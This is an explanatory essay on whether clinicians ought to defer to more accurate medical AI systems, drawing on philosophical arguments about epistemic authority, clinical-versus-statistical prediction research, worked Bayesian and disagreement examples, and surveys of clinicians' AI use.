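# Are clinicians obliged to rely on AI, and who should set the limits of that reliance?

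## What it means for a clinician to be obliged to rely on AI

Medical AI includes software that reads scans, estimates a patient's risk of disease or answers a clinician's questions about treatment. In published tests, some of these systems diagnose particular conditions about as well as specialists do. Philosophers, lawyers and regulators have therefore begun to ask what a doctor should do with the verdict of a system that is more accurate than she is. In *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, the philosophers Bjerring and Busch argue that she has a prima facie obligation (one that holds unless something weightier overrides it) to bring her own verdict into line with the system's. Whether they are right depends a good deal on the kind of obligation and the kind of system.

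### The lesion case

A man shows his general practitioner a dark patch on his shoulder. She examines it and judges it harmless, but her practice's AI system, which analyses photographs of skin lesions, classifies it as malignant. Researchers validated the system by testing it on patients whose data were not used to build it, and it made fewer mistakes than doctors like her. The example is realistic, as Bjerring and Busch cite a 2017 skin-cancer classifier whose developers reported competence comparable to a dermatologist's.

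An epistemic obligation concerns what a person ought to believe, given her evidence. The clinician's evidence used to consist of what she saw, and now it also includes the verdict of an AI system with a better record than her own. Perhaps she should now believe that the lesion is malignant, or perhaps she should only be less sure that it's harmless. Her fear of a lawsuit has no bearing on what she ought to believe, because it isn't evidence about the lesion.

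What the clinician ought to do, unlike what she ought to believe, depends on the stakes. Suppose she puts the chance of cancer at one in four. She believes that the lesion is probably harmless, but she should very likely take a biopsy (a small sample for the laboratory) anyway, because a needless biopsy leaves the patient with a scar and a missed melanoma may kill him. This is a moral obligation, which she owes to the person her decision affects. She may also be convinced that the lesion is malignant and still not remove it, because she has explained her reasons and the patient doesn't want it removed.

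Professional obligations can require more of a clinician than ordinary morality does. A medical body might, for instance, require doctors to record why they overrode an AI system, or to stay in practice at reading lesions without one. Legal obligation is narrower. The law of negligence sets a standard of care, the level of conduct below which a doctor is negligent, and a doctor can meet that standard while reasoning badly. If she sends a patient home and most competent doctors would have done the same, a court may well find no negligence, however poorly she weighed the system's output. Whether she is to blame is a further question, since she might do the wrong thing only because nobody had told her how well the system performs.

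Clinicians tend to expect that they will be the ones blamed. Dlugatch, Georgieva and Kerasidou (2024), in *AI-driven decision support systems and epistemic reliance*, interviewed eight obstetricians and five midwives in England about a planned system for interpreting babies' heart rates during labour. None of the thirteen had used it. Many thought it might make them more confident, but they still wanted final responsibility. One obstetrician remarked that in court "you can't say, 'Oh the computer told me it's okay.'" That remark concerns false reassurance, whereas the doctor with the lesion is inclined to ignore an alarm. In court, the awkward question for her would be why she ignored it.

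Pulse, a British magazine for GPs, cites a survey in which only 1% of doctors said they would follow an AI's recommendation if they disagreed with it. The other 99% wouldn't necessarily dismiss it. They might order a biopsy or ring a dermatologist, which would take the recommendation into account without adopting it.

### Consulting, accepting and deferring

An obligation to consult a system is different from an obligation to accept its output, and a doctor could have either one without the other. A hospital might require a doctor to put every lesion photograph through a classifier but leave her free to disagree with the result. Or she might have no duty to run it, perhaps because it's slow or the patient objects, but once she has seen its output she can't reasonably ignore it. A duty to consult is easier to defend because the doctor keeps her own judgement, though wrong advice can still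 lead her to abandon a correct answer.

A clinician relies on an AI system when she acts or forms a belief based on its output. She goes further and defers to it when she adopts its verdict because it is the system's, even where her own judgement differs. A source has epistemic authority for her if it is so much better placed than she is to judge a subject that its verdict deserves special weight. Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, expects AI systems to displace doctors as epistemic authorities if the systems come to outperform doctors at key clinical tasks. The obstetricians and midwives in England, by contrast, regarded themselves as the authorities and wanted to judge the system's reliability on their own terms.

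To trust someone is to rely on them with a further attitude towards them, such as confidence in their goodwill. Hatherley illustrates the difference with a burglar who relies on a homeowner to leave the house at nine on Monday, as she always does. It would be odd to say that he trusts her to do it. Philosophers dispute whether anyone can trust an AI system in this fuller sense, so "reliance" is the safer word for what a doctor may be obliged to do. Dlugatch and colleagues, however, use "epistemic trust" to mean a willingness to accept new information as trustworthy and relevant, which is closer to reliance.

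### Kinds of system

The lesion classifier is an example of decision support, which gives a clinician a prediction, diagnosis or recommendation that she may accept or reject. The output of an autonomous system takes effect without a clinician reviewing the case. Bjerring and Busch point to a device that the US Food and Drug Administration approved in 2018, which makes screening decisions about diabetic retinopathy (eye damage from diabetes) with no clinician interpreting the result. The treating clinician can't choose whether to defer to such a device, so responsibility moves to the people who chose to install it and the regulator who allowed them to. A duty to rely is therefore mainly an issue for decision support. The boundary is less firm in practice, since a doctor who accepts every output without reading it is using decision support as an autonomous system.

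Systems also differ in what they produce. A predictive model takes a fixed kind of input, such as a photograph, and returns a fixed kind of output, such as a category or a probability. The system that the obstetricians and midwives discussed is a predictive model. Its developers used data from 60,000 births, and it combines the heart-rate trace with other clinical risk factors to assess risk. Researchers can compare a predictive model's outputs with what later happened to patients and count the errors.

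A doctor using a language model types a question in her own words and gets a prose answer that depends on what she thought to mention. The answer may contain five claims, of which four are right. Researchers can score the model on a set of test questions, but her question may not resemble any of them. This makes it much harder to say exactly what it means for the model to be "more accurate than the doctor".

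### What "more accurate" means in numbers

Even a classifier's accuracy takes more than one number to describe. Sensitivity is the share of malignant lesions that a system flags, and specificity is the share of harmless lesions that it clears. If 10 of 100 lesions are malignant, a system with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 9 of the 10 malignant lesions and clears 81 of the 90 harmless ones. The other 9 harmless lesions are false alarms, so half of the 18 lesions it flags are malignant.

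Where cancer is rarer, a flag from the same system is less likely to be correct. Among 1,000 lesions with 10 cancers, it would still flag 9 of the cancers, along with 99 lesions that aren't cancerous, so only one flag in twelve would be correct.

Some systems give a probability instead of a yes or no. Calibration is how closely those probabilities match how often the predicted outcome happens. If a system rates 20 lesions as 30% likely to be malignant and 6 of them are, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 2 are, it overstates the risk. A system could rank every cancer above every harmless lesion and still be poorly calibrated, for example by giving probabilities that are twice as high as they should be.

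The doctor can't tell from these figures how often the system is right when it disagrees with her, which is what she most needs to know. Suppose that on the same 100 lesions she catches 7 of the 10 cancers and clears 78 of the 90 harmless lesions. She is worse than the system on both counts, with 85 correct verdicts to its 90. There could easily be 8 lesions that she calls harmless and the system calls malignant, of which 2 are cancers she missed and 6 are the system's false alarms. She would be right in 6 of these 8 cases, even though the system is more accurate overall. The system's lead comes from the lesions that she calls malignant and it calls harmless. There would be 9 of those, and the system would be right every time. She should still do a biopsy when only the system calls a lesion malignant, because a one-in-four chance of cancer is ample reason for one.

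### How many clinicians use AI, and for what

The American Medical Association (AMA), a professional body for US doctors, surveyed 1,692 physicians in January and February 2026. Its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) reports that 72% of those who answered the question had built at least one of 17 listed uses of AI into their practice, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. Some of the rise may come from changes to the survey, since the 2026 version listed more uses and counted some partly completed questionnaires. The AMA's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, and the summary at the front of the survey report both give the share of physicians who use AI as 81%. The 72% is the better measure of use, because the detailed results label the 81% "any awareness or use" and include in it the 9% who were uncertain which uses their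 practice offered.

The table gives the share of physicians who reported each of the most common uses.

| Use of AI | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of medical research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 20% | 30% |
| Billing codes, medical charts or visit notes | 21% | 28% |
| Chart summaries | 12% | 28% |
| Draft replies to patients' messages | 9% | 19% |
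| Translation | 14% | 18% |
| Assistive diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

Physicians could choose several uses, so the paperwork rows can't be added together to get a total. Only 17% report using AI for diagnosis, which is fewer than a quarter of those who use AI at all. Most of the doctors counted in the headline figure may therefore not have faced anything like the lesion case. Research summaries are harder to classify, since a doctor who asks for the current standard of care on suspicious moles may well be seeing a patient with one.

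Logs of what clinicians type suggest that many use AI to help make clinical decisions. A study in the medical journal *JAMA* in October 2026 covered 950,000 US physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners who used OpenEvidence, an AI platform that answers clinical questions. Monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, and 51.9% of queries concerned clinical decisions. TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* reports that treatment and management made up 33.1% of physicians' queries and diagnosis 13.9%. About 70% of surgeons' queries were on non-surgical topics, where a surgeon is presumably less able to spot a bad answer. OpenEvidence supplied the data and employs three of the study's authors. Everyone in the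 sample had chosen to use the platform, so the study can't establish how common such use is among clinicians generally.

A survey from November 2026 found wider use of AI than the AMA did. Thompson (2026), in *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds*, reports that 89% of 1,007 US clinicians had used AI for work in the past year, while only 20% had any formal training in it. Among primary care doctors, 53% had used it to review test results or imaging and 50% to write clinical notes. The 53% is compatible with the AMA's 17% for diagnosis because the surveys asked different questions, and a doctor can have used AI to review a result without making assistive diagnosis part of their practice.

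British figures are lower. *AI*, an article from the Nuffield Trust, a health-policy think tank, reports that 28% of 2,108 GPs surveyed in 2025 were using AI in clinical practice. The newspaper Eastern Eye reported that 57% of those users relied on it for notes and documentation and 28% for help with difficult clinical decisions. The second group is about 8% of all the GPs surveyed. In a smaller survey by the Royal College of Physicians (RCP), 69% of the 305 respondents on this point used personal access to ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot for clinical questions, and 15% used a specifically medical AI tool for diagnosis. The AI tool these doctors usually consult is a general-purpose chatbot, which is very different from a skin-lesion classifier with a known error rate.

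*Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care*, a bulletin from the health-policy research organisation KFF, reports that California enacted a law in 2026 requiring health facilities to ensure that clinicians retain independent judgement when they use clinical AI tools. Such a law protects clinicians' freedom to disagree with an AI tool but doesn't settle whether they should. When is a clinician obliged to rely on an AI system, and should clinicians set the limits of that reliance case by case, or should policy makers set them in advance?

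## The case for a duty to follow the more accurate system

The argument for the duty starts from an ordinary request for help. A GP is looking at a magnetic resonance (MR) image and isn't sure how to read it. Bjerring and Busch take it as obvious that he should adopt the opinion a specialist in such images would form, and they extend the same reasoning from the specialist to a machine:

1. The GP should adopt the specialist's reading, because the specialist knows more about the field, diagnoses more reliably and makes more accurate predictions from the image.
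2. An AI system outperforms the specialist in every respect in which the specialist outperforms the GP.
3. The system therefore stands to the specialist as the specialist stands to the GP.
4. So the specialist should bring her verdict into line with the system's.

### What the argument assumes

Few people would dispute the first step, partly because the GP in the example has no firm opinion to give up. But the doctor who examined the patch on her patient's shoulder has already judged it harmless. Asking her to abandon that judgment is a bigger demand than asking an undecided colleague to adopt one, and the MR image example doesn't show that she should abandon it.

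The argument for this duty depends mostly on the claim that the system outperforms the specialist. Bjerring and Busch cite some early results in support. In one study, a classifier and two expert neuroradiologists used brain scans to tell recurring tumours from tissue killed by radiation. The classifier got 12 of 15 cases right and the neuroradiologists got 7 and 8, but 15 cases is a very small sample. In another study, a system that recommends referrals for retinal disease had an error rate of 5.5%, against 6.7% and 6.8% for the two best retina specialists, a difference of only about one patient in 80.

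Bjerring and Busch don't base their argument on these results. They point out that researchers had trouble reproducing machine-learning studies, that the field had no standard measures for comparing systems with doctors, and that developers didn't have to publish the situations in which their systems fail. They then assume that the technology has outgrown these "childhood diseases", and consider only systems that surpass human practitioners in accuracy, reliability and knowledge within a medical domain. Their argument therefore doesn't oblige a doctor to follow a system that falls short of that standard, even if her hospital has bought it.

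Even with such a system, the duty is only prima facie. Bjerring and Busch mention two things that might override it. Patients might have a right to withdraw from AI-assisted diagnosis and treatment, or medical judgement might include practical know-how that nobody can encode in software. That right would give the doctor a reason to act against a verdict that may well be correct. Know-how is a stranger example, because if it helps doctors get diagnoses right, a system without it isn't superior to them in every respect, and the duty never arises.

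In a note, Bjerring and Busch discuss a reviewer's suggestion that the duty might bind junior doctors more strongly than experienced ones. In the retinal study, the gap between the system and the clinicians narrowed considerably once the clinicians could see the patient's history and notes as well as the scan. A junior doctor may have less information than an experienced one, and would then have more reason to take the output at face value. Bjerring and Busch set the suggestion aside because they assume a system with more information than even an expert has, but it still applies to a real system that is given only the image.

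### The track-record argument

The best-known argument for why a doctor should give up a verdict she has already reached goes back to Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher who wrote mainly about political authority. Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, models her account of authority over belief on his. On this account, if a person conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing what someone else believes than by working it out herself, she should let the other's belief replace her own reasons on the matter, not merely add it to them. Philosophers call this preemption. Zagzebski developed the account to defend traditional authorities, including the teaching authority of the Catholic Church, but it isn't limited to people and institutions. According to *Epistemic Authority*, a review of her book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, an object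 or even a strategy can play the same part.

The argument for preemption is that it reduces mistakes. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, quotes Raz as saying that when he endorses the authority's judgement, "my rate of mistakes declines and equals that of the authority". If he makes exceptions whenever his own reasons feel strong, he will sometimes correct the authority, but he will more often replace a correct judgement with a wrong one. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, applies this reasoning to AI systems but ultimately rejects it, arguing that users should weigh a system's output with their other evidence.

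Bjerring and Busch need only a duty for the doctor to align her verdict with the system's, which is weaker than preemption. Jäger distinguishes adopting an authority's belief from replacing one's own reasons with it, and this duty requires only the adoption. A doctor who still considers all her own reasons, but gives the system's record a lot of weight, will usually reach the same verdict as a colleague who has set hers aside. Their verdicts differ when the first doctor's own reasons are unusually good.

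A lower error rate does not by itself create a duty. Zagzebski writes about what a rational person "should" believe and avoids the language of duty. Keren goes further in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*. He thinks an authority differs from a merely trustworthy person because, once the authority has given a view, it would be irresponsible to form one's belief by weighing the evidence oneself. He argues from the way people criticise each other. If I tell you to believe something on a scientist's authority, I can't also complain that you failed to weigh all the evidence available to you. If he is right, a hospital can't consistently tell its doctors both to defer to a system and to weigh each of its outputs against everything else they know. *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) examines whether experts' opinions bind anyone in this way, which is still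 disputed.

### Clinicians against formulas

Psychologists were debating whether clinicians should defer to statistical formulas long before neural networks were used in medicine. In 1954, the clinical psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which reviewed about 20 studies in which clinicians and simple formulas had predicted the same outcomes, such as who would do well in training or break parole. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the clinicians or better.

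Later meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, found a smaller but consistent advantage for formulas. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) examined 136 studies of health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and clinicians in 6% to 16%, depending on the analysis. The clinicians' experience made little difference. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Ægisdóttir et al., 2006) found a modest advantage for formulas in predictions about mental health.

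This literature makes the assumption of a superior system more plausible, because a source can outperform clinicians while being far less sophisticated than the systems Bjerring and Busch imagine. Its support for a duty to defer is less direct. In many of the studies, the clinician and the formula were about equally accurate, and a doctor gains little by deferring to a source that is about as good as she is. Most of the studies also compared a clinician's prediction with a formula's, whereas a doctor with decision support can consider both.

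### When the doctor and the system disagree

Suppose an AI system gets a yes-or-no diagnosis right in 90 of 100 cases and a doctor gets it right in 80. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the doctor is just as likely to be wrong in the cases the system gets wrong as in the others. Both are right in 72 cases (90% of 80) and both are wrong in 2 (10% of 20). They disagree in the other 26, where the system is right in 18 (69%) and the doctor in 8.

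A doctor who always follows the system is right in 90 cases. If she tosses a coin whenever they disagree, she is right in 85. If she sides with the system in a random 69% of disagreements, matching how often it is right in them, she is right in about 87. If she consults the system but never changes her mind, she is right in 80. Hatherley similarly argues that, across medicine, AI can reduce human error only if clinicians usually give more weight to a highly reliable system than to their own judgement.

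Still, the doctor is right in nearly a third of the disagreements, and her share grows as the system's lead shrinks. An expert who is told that a system is more accurate than she is should therefore ask by how much. Jäger remarks that we wouldn't normally call someone an authority for us if they were right 80% of the time and we were right 78% of the time. If our errors were independent of theirs, they would be right in only 53% of our disagreements. On the same assumption, the retinal system would be right in about 55% of its disagreements with the best specialist.

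In practice, errors are seldom independent. A blurred photograph can mislead both the doctor and the system, and a system that learned from doctors' diagnoses may have picked up their mistakes. In the table, their accuracy stays fixed at 90 and 80 cases in 100, while the number of cases that both get wrong varies.

| Cases both get wrong | Disagreements | System right when they disagree | Both right when they agree |
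|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 20 (67%) | 70 of 70 (100%) |
| 2 (independent errors) | 26 | 18 (69%) | 72 of 74 (97%) |
| 8 | 14 | 12 (86%) | 78 of 86 (91%) |
| 10 | 10 | 10 (100%) | 80 of 90 (89%) |

The more the doctor's errors overlap with the system's, the stronger the case for following the system when they disagree. In the bottom row, the doctor catches none of the system's mistakes, so she has nothing to contribute. Overlap also makes agreement less reassuring. If their errors are independent, a diagnosis they agree on is wrong about once in 37 cases, but if they share 8 errors, it is wrong about once in 11.

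A doctor's special knowledge of a case can be a reason to override the system. Meehl gave the example of a well-founded formula that predicts that a certain professor will go to the cinema on Friday night. Anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. Suppose the doctor has such knowledge in 6 of the 26 disagreements and is right in 5 of those 6. If she overrides the system in those 6 cases and follows it in the other 20, she is right in 94 cases out of 100, which is more than either she or the system would get right alone.

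But a hunch can feel much like a broken-leg case. If she overrides the system in six disagreements only because she feels confident, and her confidence is unrelated to who is right, she drops to about 88. Meehl thought clinicians often do this. In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), he and fellow psychologists Robyn Dawes and David Faust reported that clinicians who are free to make exceptions make too many, and overturn more correct predictions than incorrect ones.

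Bjerring and Busch assume that clinicians have no special knowledge, because the system they describe draws on all the medical evidence available in its domain. But a system could have processed every published paper on melanoma and still have no record that a particular patient's mole began to itch last month. Whether it has better evidence than the clinician about that patient depends on what someone has entered into it.

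### Pressure to defer

A doctor also has a self-interested reason to follow the system, even when she has good grounds to disagree with it. If she follows it and it's wrong, she can point to its record, but if she overrides it and she's wrong, she has ignored a source she knew to be more accurate than herself. Deferring for this reason would be a form of defensive medicine, in which doctors choose tests or treatments to protect themselves from blame.

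The pressure to defer to the system is greatest when a doctor has no time to look again. It may also lead her to read a lesion's ambiguous features as signs of cancer once she knows that the system has classified it as malignant. A hospital could find that its doctors hardly ever override a system and wrongly conclude that they all think its judgments are better than theirs, when some may just be protecting themselves from blame.

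Partridge, Gillespie and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, gathered the views of 30 clinicians who look for skin cancer, mostly in Australia and New Zealand, on how they fit AI into their decisions. They were 17 dermatologists, 6 GPs and 7 melanographers (who photograph and screen patients' skin). Twenty-five had some experience with AI tools, though often in research or with tools that no regulator had approved for diagnosis.

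These clinicians saw four possible roles for AI: one tool among many, a check on a decision they had already made, a second opinion in a hard case, or an expert guide to consult before deciding. Partridge and colleagues argue that the role of expert guide may create a duty to follow the AI's advice. Clinicians ought to treat patients on the best information available, so a clinician who accepts the AI as the expert will find it hard to justify ignoring it. This is the researchers' inference, and the clinicians didn't report feeling such a duty. Experienced clinicians mostly preferred to make up their own minds before looking at the output. One dermatologist would cut out a worrying lesion even if the AI or a colleague classed it as benign.

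A clinician probably can't avoid the duty by using the AI only to check her own judgment. Whether she opens the software first or last, she ends up with the same evidence, and if the system is more accurate than she is, its disagreement should count for just as much. Partridge and colleagues suggest that a clinician's freedom to overrule the AI becomes hard to defend once she knows that it is the more accurate of the two. A better reason for looking at the lesion first is that her verdict is then independent of the system's, so she learns much more from their agreement than she would if she had already seen the output.

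The interviews also complicate the idea that junior doctors have the stronger duty. If errors are independent, a junior who is right in 70 cases out of 100 would be wrong in 27 of her 34 disagreements with the system, so she stands to gain more by following it than her seniors do. Yet many of the clinicians worried about novices in particular. One dermatologist had expected AI to help non-experts most but came to believe the opposite, because recognizing the system's mistakes takes experience. Another clinician feared that novices who lean on AI would never acquire that experience, so deferring may help a junior's current patients but leave her less able to treat later ones. The study recorded what clinicians thought and didn't test their accuracy.

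The interviewees knew at first hand how much a photograph leaves out. One melanographer listed facts unavailable to the AI: how long the lesion had been there, whether it came and went, whether it felt rough or soft, and whether it was sore. A dermatologist described looking at a patient with 100 lesions and many risk factors, whereas the AI has only an image. Some of this information could be added to future systems. Until it is, it is what's most likely to give clinicians a good reason to overrule the AI.

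### From the average to the patient

If a doctor knows nothing that sets a case apart, a system's better average is a good reason to follow it. But she always knows at least one thing about a disagreement, which is its direction. In the lesion example, she was usually right when only the system raised the alarm, and the same happens with independent errors. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and that the system is right about 90% of the sick patients and 90% of the healthy ones, while the doctor is right about 80% of each. If their errors are independent within each group, they still disagree in 26% of cases, and the system is still right in 69% of those. The two kinds of disagreement look nothing alike, however:

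| | Cases | System right |
|---|---|---|
| Only the system finds disease | 90 | 18 (20%) |
| Only the doctor finds disease | 170 | 162 (95%) |

A well-designed system can still be wrong in four out of five of the cases where it finds disease and the doctor doesn't. Half the patients it flags are sick, so a reported 50% chance of disease would be accurate for flagged patients as a group. That chance falls to 20% when the doctor examines the patient and finds no disease, because her finding is evidence that the system didn't have.

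A system's greater overall accuracy is therefore not enough to oblige a doctor to adopt its verdict in each case. Bjerring and Busch could reply that their imagined system would already have accounted for whatever the doctor noticed. Her verdict would then add nothing and the duty would hold, but few doctors will ever use such a system.

As with the biopsy, the doctor may have to act on an alarm even when she is right to think it false. This can also be true of her own alarms. In the 170 cases where she finds disease and the system does not, she should believe the system. But eight of those patients are sick, which may be enough to justify the dermatologist who removes a lesion that the AI classed as benign.

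Suppose instead that she cared only about being right as often as possible. If she diagnosed the disease only when both she and the system found it, she would be right in 954 cases out of 1,000, compared with 900 for the system alone. But she would miss 28 of the 100 sick patients, while the system alone would miss 10, and hardly any patient would want the extra accuracy on those terms.

A duty to believe is not enough to create a duty to act, and Keren's comparison of two kinds of authority helps to explain why. A government can create a duty where none existed, as when it orders everyone to drive on the left. An authority on matters of fact can only pass on reasons that already exist. If a specialist has no good grounds for her diagnosis, announcing it doesn't give anyone else good grounds. An AI system's output is like the specialist's diagnosis, even when it is phrased as a recommendation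 to operate. It can give the doctor a reason to believe that a lesion is malignant, but her duty to act comes from what she owes the patient. Bjerring and Busch accept that doctor and patient may look for another treatment if the one the system recommends conflicts with values central to the patient's life.

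## The case for weighing AI advice with one's own evidence

In the example of 1,000 patients, a doctor who found no disease in a patient the AI system had flagged could lower her estimate of the chance of disease from 50% to 20%. She combined the system's verdict with her own finding instead of simply adopting or dismissing it. Lange thinks people should generally use AI this way. He defends a total evidence view, on which an authority's verdict is one strong reason that its user weighs with all her other reasons.

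Lange accepts that some AI systems are epistemic authorities, drawing on the philosopher Rico Hauswald's work on "artificial epistemic authorities". For Hauswald, an authority need only be better placed to supply reliable knowledge, so a skin-lesion classifier with a good enough record could qualify. Some other accounts would rule it out because they require an authority to have beliefs and be able to give reasons for them. Even if a classifier is an authority, that does not settle whether its verdict should replace the doctor's own reasons, as preemption requires, or be added to them.

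### What a doctor loses by setting her reasons aside

Even a source with a better track record can lack something the user knows. This is an old objection to preemption, and Lange thinks it is more serious for AI, because a system's good record encourages users to assume that it has already allowed for whatever they know. A GP who rings a dermatologist can tell from the dermatologist's questions whether he knows that the mole itches. Because a classifier asks no questions, the GP may never wonder whether its input included the itch.

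Preemption can also keep people relying on a bad authority. Someone who has replaced her own reasons with a leader's beliefs has few reasons left to question the leader. Lange argues that AI makes this harder to escape, because people show they may be unreliable when they hesitate or contradict themselves, and a system that returns only a verdict does neither. He mostly has in mind systems that shape what people see and read, but something similar could happen in a hospital. If doctors copy a system's verdicts into patients' records, and the hospital later checks the system against those records, the system will seem to be right nearly every time.

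Lange also objects that preemption cuts a doctor off from the grounds of her own belief. If she lets a specialist's opinion replace her reasons, she can usually ask for his. If she defers to an opaque system, she can't follow how it reached its output, so she has no reasons to replace her own. A defender of preemption could answer that she hasn't forgotten what she saw, and that her patient would prefer a correct judgment she can't explain to a well-reasoned mistake. That seems a fair answer when her reasons would add nothing to the system's output. When they would add something, ignoring them makes her less accurate, so the objection about missing evidence weakens the case for preemption most.

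### Deference by default

Lange's alternative isn't to weigh everything afresh each time. A doctor should defer to a system with a well-established advantage over her unless one of four exceptions applies:

- The question lies outside the domain in which researchers validated the system.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same error.
- A comparably reliable authority, human or AI, disagrees.
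- She has evidence of her own that the system plausibly did not take into account.

Philosophers call information of this sort a defeater because it removes or weakens the justification for accepting a verdict. Lange mentions two ways it can do this. It may undercut the verdict by casting doubt on the source. If the doctor learns that a classifier performs badly on dark skin, and her patient has dark skin, she loses much of her reason to think the lesion is malignant but gains no reason to think it is harmless. Or it may rebut the verdict by supplying evidence against it, as a biopsy that finds no cancer would.

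Few current systems would qualify for this default deference. Lange requires sustained accuracy within a domain, continuing checks on reliability, and a way for users to find out when an exception applies. He thinks narrow systems for medical imaging come closest. The general-purpose chatbots that many British doctors consult fall far short, since it's hard to say what their validated domain would be.

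The rule also gives hospitals a reason unrelated to blame for keeping a human in charge, because somebody has to notice when one of the exceptions applies.

### Combining a result with a new finding

Lange doesn't say how to calculate the weight of a system's output. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, provides a way.

Suppose again that 10% of patients have a disease, which makes the odds 1 to 9, and that the AI system has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. A positive result is nine times as likely in a sick patient as in a healthy one (90% against 10%). The doctor multiplies the odds by this figure, called the likelihood ratio, and gets 9 to 9, which is the familiar 50% chance of disease.

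She then notices something the system had no access to. It is five times as common in healthy patients as in sick ones, so its likelihood ratio is 0.2. Multiplying even odds by 0.2 gives odds of 1 to 5, or about a 17% chance that the patient is sick.

The same calculation is easier to follow in numbers of patients. Among 1,000 people, the system flags 90 who are sick and 90 who are healthy. Suppose the doctor's finding occurs in 10% of sick patients and 50% of healthy ones. Of the 180 people flagged, 9 sick and 45 healthy patients will have the finding, so one in six of those 54 is sick. A doctor who had set her own evidence aside would still put the chance of sickness at 50%, three times the correct figure.

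The finding lowers the chance this far only because the system hadn't used it. Suppose instead that the doctor entered it along with the photograph, and the system reported a 50% chance of disease. From the photograph alone, it would have put the odds at 5 to 1, or 83%, and the finding lowered them to even. If she multiplies the odds by 0.2 again, she counts the finding twice and gets 17% instead of the correct 50%.

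A bare yes or no is trickier because it doesn't show how close the patient came to the cut-off. But a system that makes proper use of a reassuring finding will flag a patient who has it only if the photograph looks worse than it would otherwise need to, so the doctor would still be wrong to apply the full discount for that finding.

In practice, a doctor's evidence will often partly overlap with the system's. She may be reassured by a lesion's regular border, but the border is also visible in the photograph the system analyzed. Even the patient's history can overlap, if marks present since childhood tend to look different from new ones. She needs the finding's likelihood ratio among patients with the same system result. If that ratio is 0.5, a 50% chance of disease falls to 33%, and if it is 1, the chance stays the same. Doctors will seldom have this number, so they can only ask themselves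 how much of what they noticed was already in the system's input.

### Broken legs

Meehl's professor, who won't be going to the cinema because he has just broken his leg, is an extreme case of the same calculation. The formula doesn't include the fracture, whose likelihood ratio is close to zero, so the formula's record hardly matters. Nobody needs clinical intuition to see that a broken leg will keep him from going.

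Hirmiz (2024), in *The Ethical Implications of AI in Healthcare*, gives an example from chess. A player knows that all her friend's strategies depend on the queen, so she gives up her own queen to take it. She wins within a few moves, but a chess engine later marks the move as a blunder. Hirmiz also imagines a trans woman who takes oestrogen as part of her transition. An AI system might treat her high oestrogen level as a sign of illness and recommend lowering it.

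The hormone case fits the broken-leg example better than the chess case does. A doctor who knows about the injections knows why the level is high and can check the prescription. The chess player has a theory about her friend, and winning doesn't prove it, since she might have won anyway. Much clinical experience is probably more like her theory than like knowing about a broken leg.

### Peer, superior or instrument

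Philosophers have written extensively about how to respond to disagreement, and their advice depends on who disagrees with you. Hirmiz uses the philosopher Thomas Kelly's definition of an epistemic peer as someone who is as familiar with the evidence as you are and your equal in virtues such as intelligence, thoughtfulness and freedom from bias. On the "equal weight view", associated with Adam Elga and David Christensen, you should give a peer's assessment the same weight as your own. If two equally good radiologists reach opposite verdicts with equal confidence, each should then regard the question as open. Critics object that a radiologist who has read the scan correctly shouldn't have to compromise with a colleague who has misread it.

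An AI system is rarely a doctor's peer in this sense. It may draw on far more data than she has ever seen, while she has the patient in front of her.

Elga counts a source as your superior if, supposing the two of you disagree, it is more than 50% likely to be right. This definition is useful in medicine because it concerns disagreements, not overall accuracy. A system can meet it for one kind of disagreement and fail it for another, as in the example of the 1,000 patients. The doctor in that example should treat the system as her superior when it clears a patient she is worried about, but not when it flags a patient she isn't worried about.

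Hirmiz denies that AI systems are superiors, partly because a doctor who always deferred to one would have nothing left to decide. That may be a reason not to treat a system as a superior, but it doesn't show that the system isn't one. Hirmiz also argues that AI systems lack understanding. They can't explain why a treatment suits a patient, or notice that a recommendation clashes with everything else about her. This makes broken-leg errors more likely, but a system without understanding can still be right more often than the doctor when the two disagree, just as a thermometer measures a fever better than a hand on the forehead.

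Hirmiz prefers to call such a system an "epistemic nudge", superior to the doctor in some ways and inferior in others. He compares it to a urine test for drugs, which doctors use while knowing that it can give false results. The comparison is a good one because a doctor applies the same Bayesian calculation to a urine test. She considers how often the test gives this result in people who have and haven't taken the drug, and combines that with what else she knows, instead of splitting the difference between the result and her own opinion.

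A doctor who treats AI as an instrument can still end up almost deferring to it. If the system's sensitivity and specificity were both 99.9%, a positive result would raise the 10% chance of disease to 99%, and the doctor's reassuring finding would lower it only to about 96%.

### Calling in another doctor

Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, ask whether AI could replace the colleague who gives a second opinion. Doctors seek such opinions informally, patients ask for them when they doubt a diagnosis, and breast-cancer screening in Germany triggers one automatically. When two doctors disagree, they can exchange reasons until one persuades the other or they agree to run more tests. Kempt and Nagel argue that a doctor can't do this with an AI system. She can't ignore its diagnosis or argue with it, and if she follows it because of the system's track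 record, she has picked a side without resolving the disagreement.

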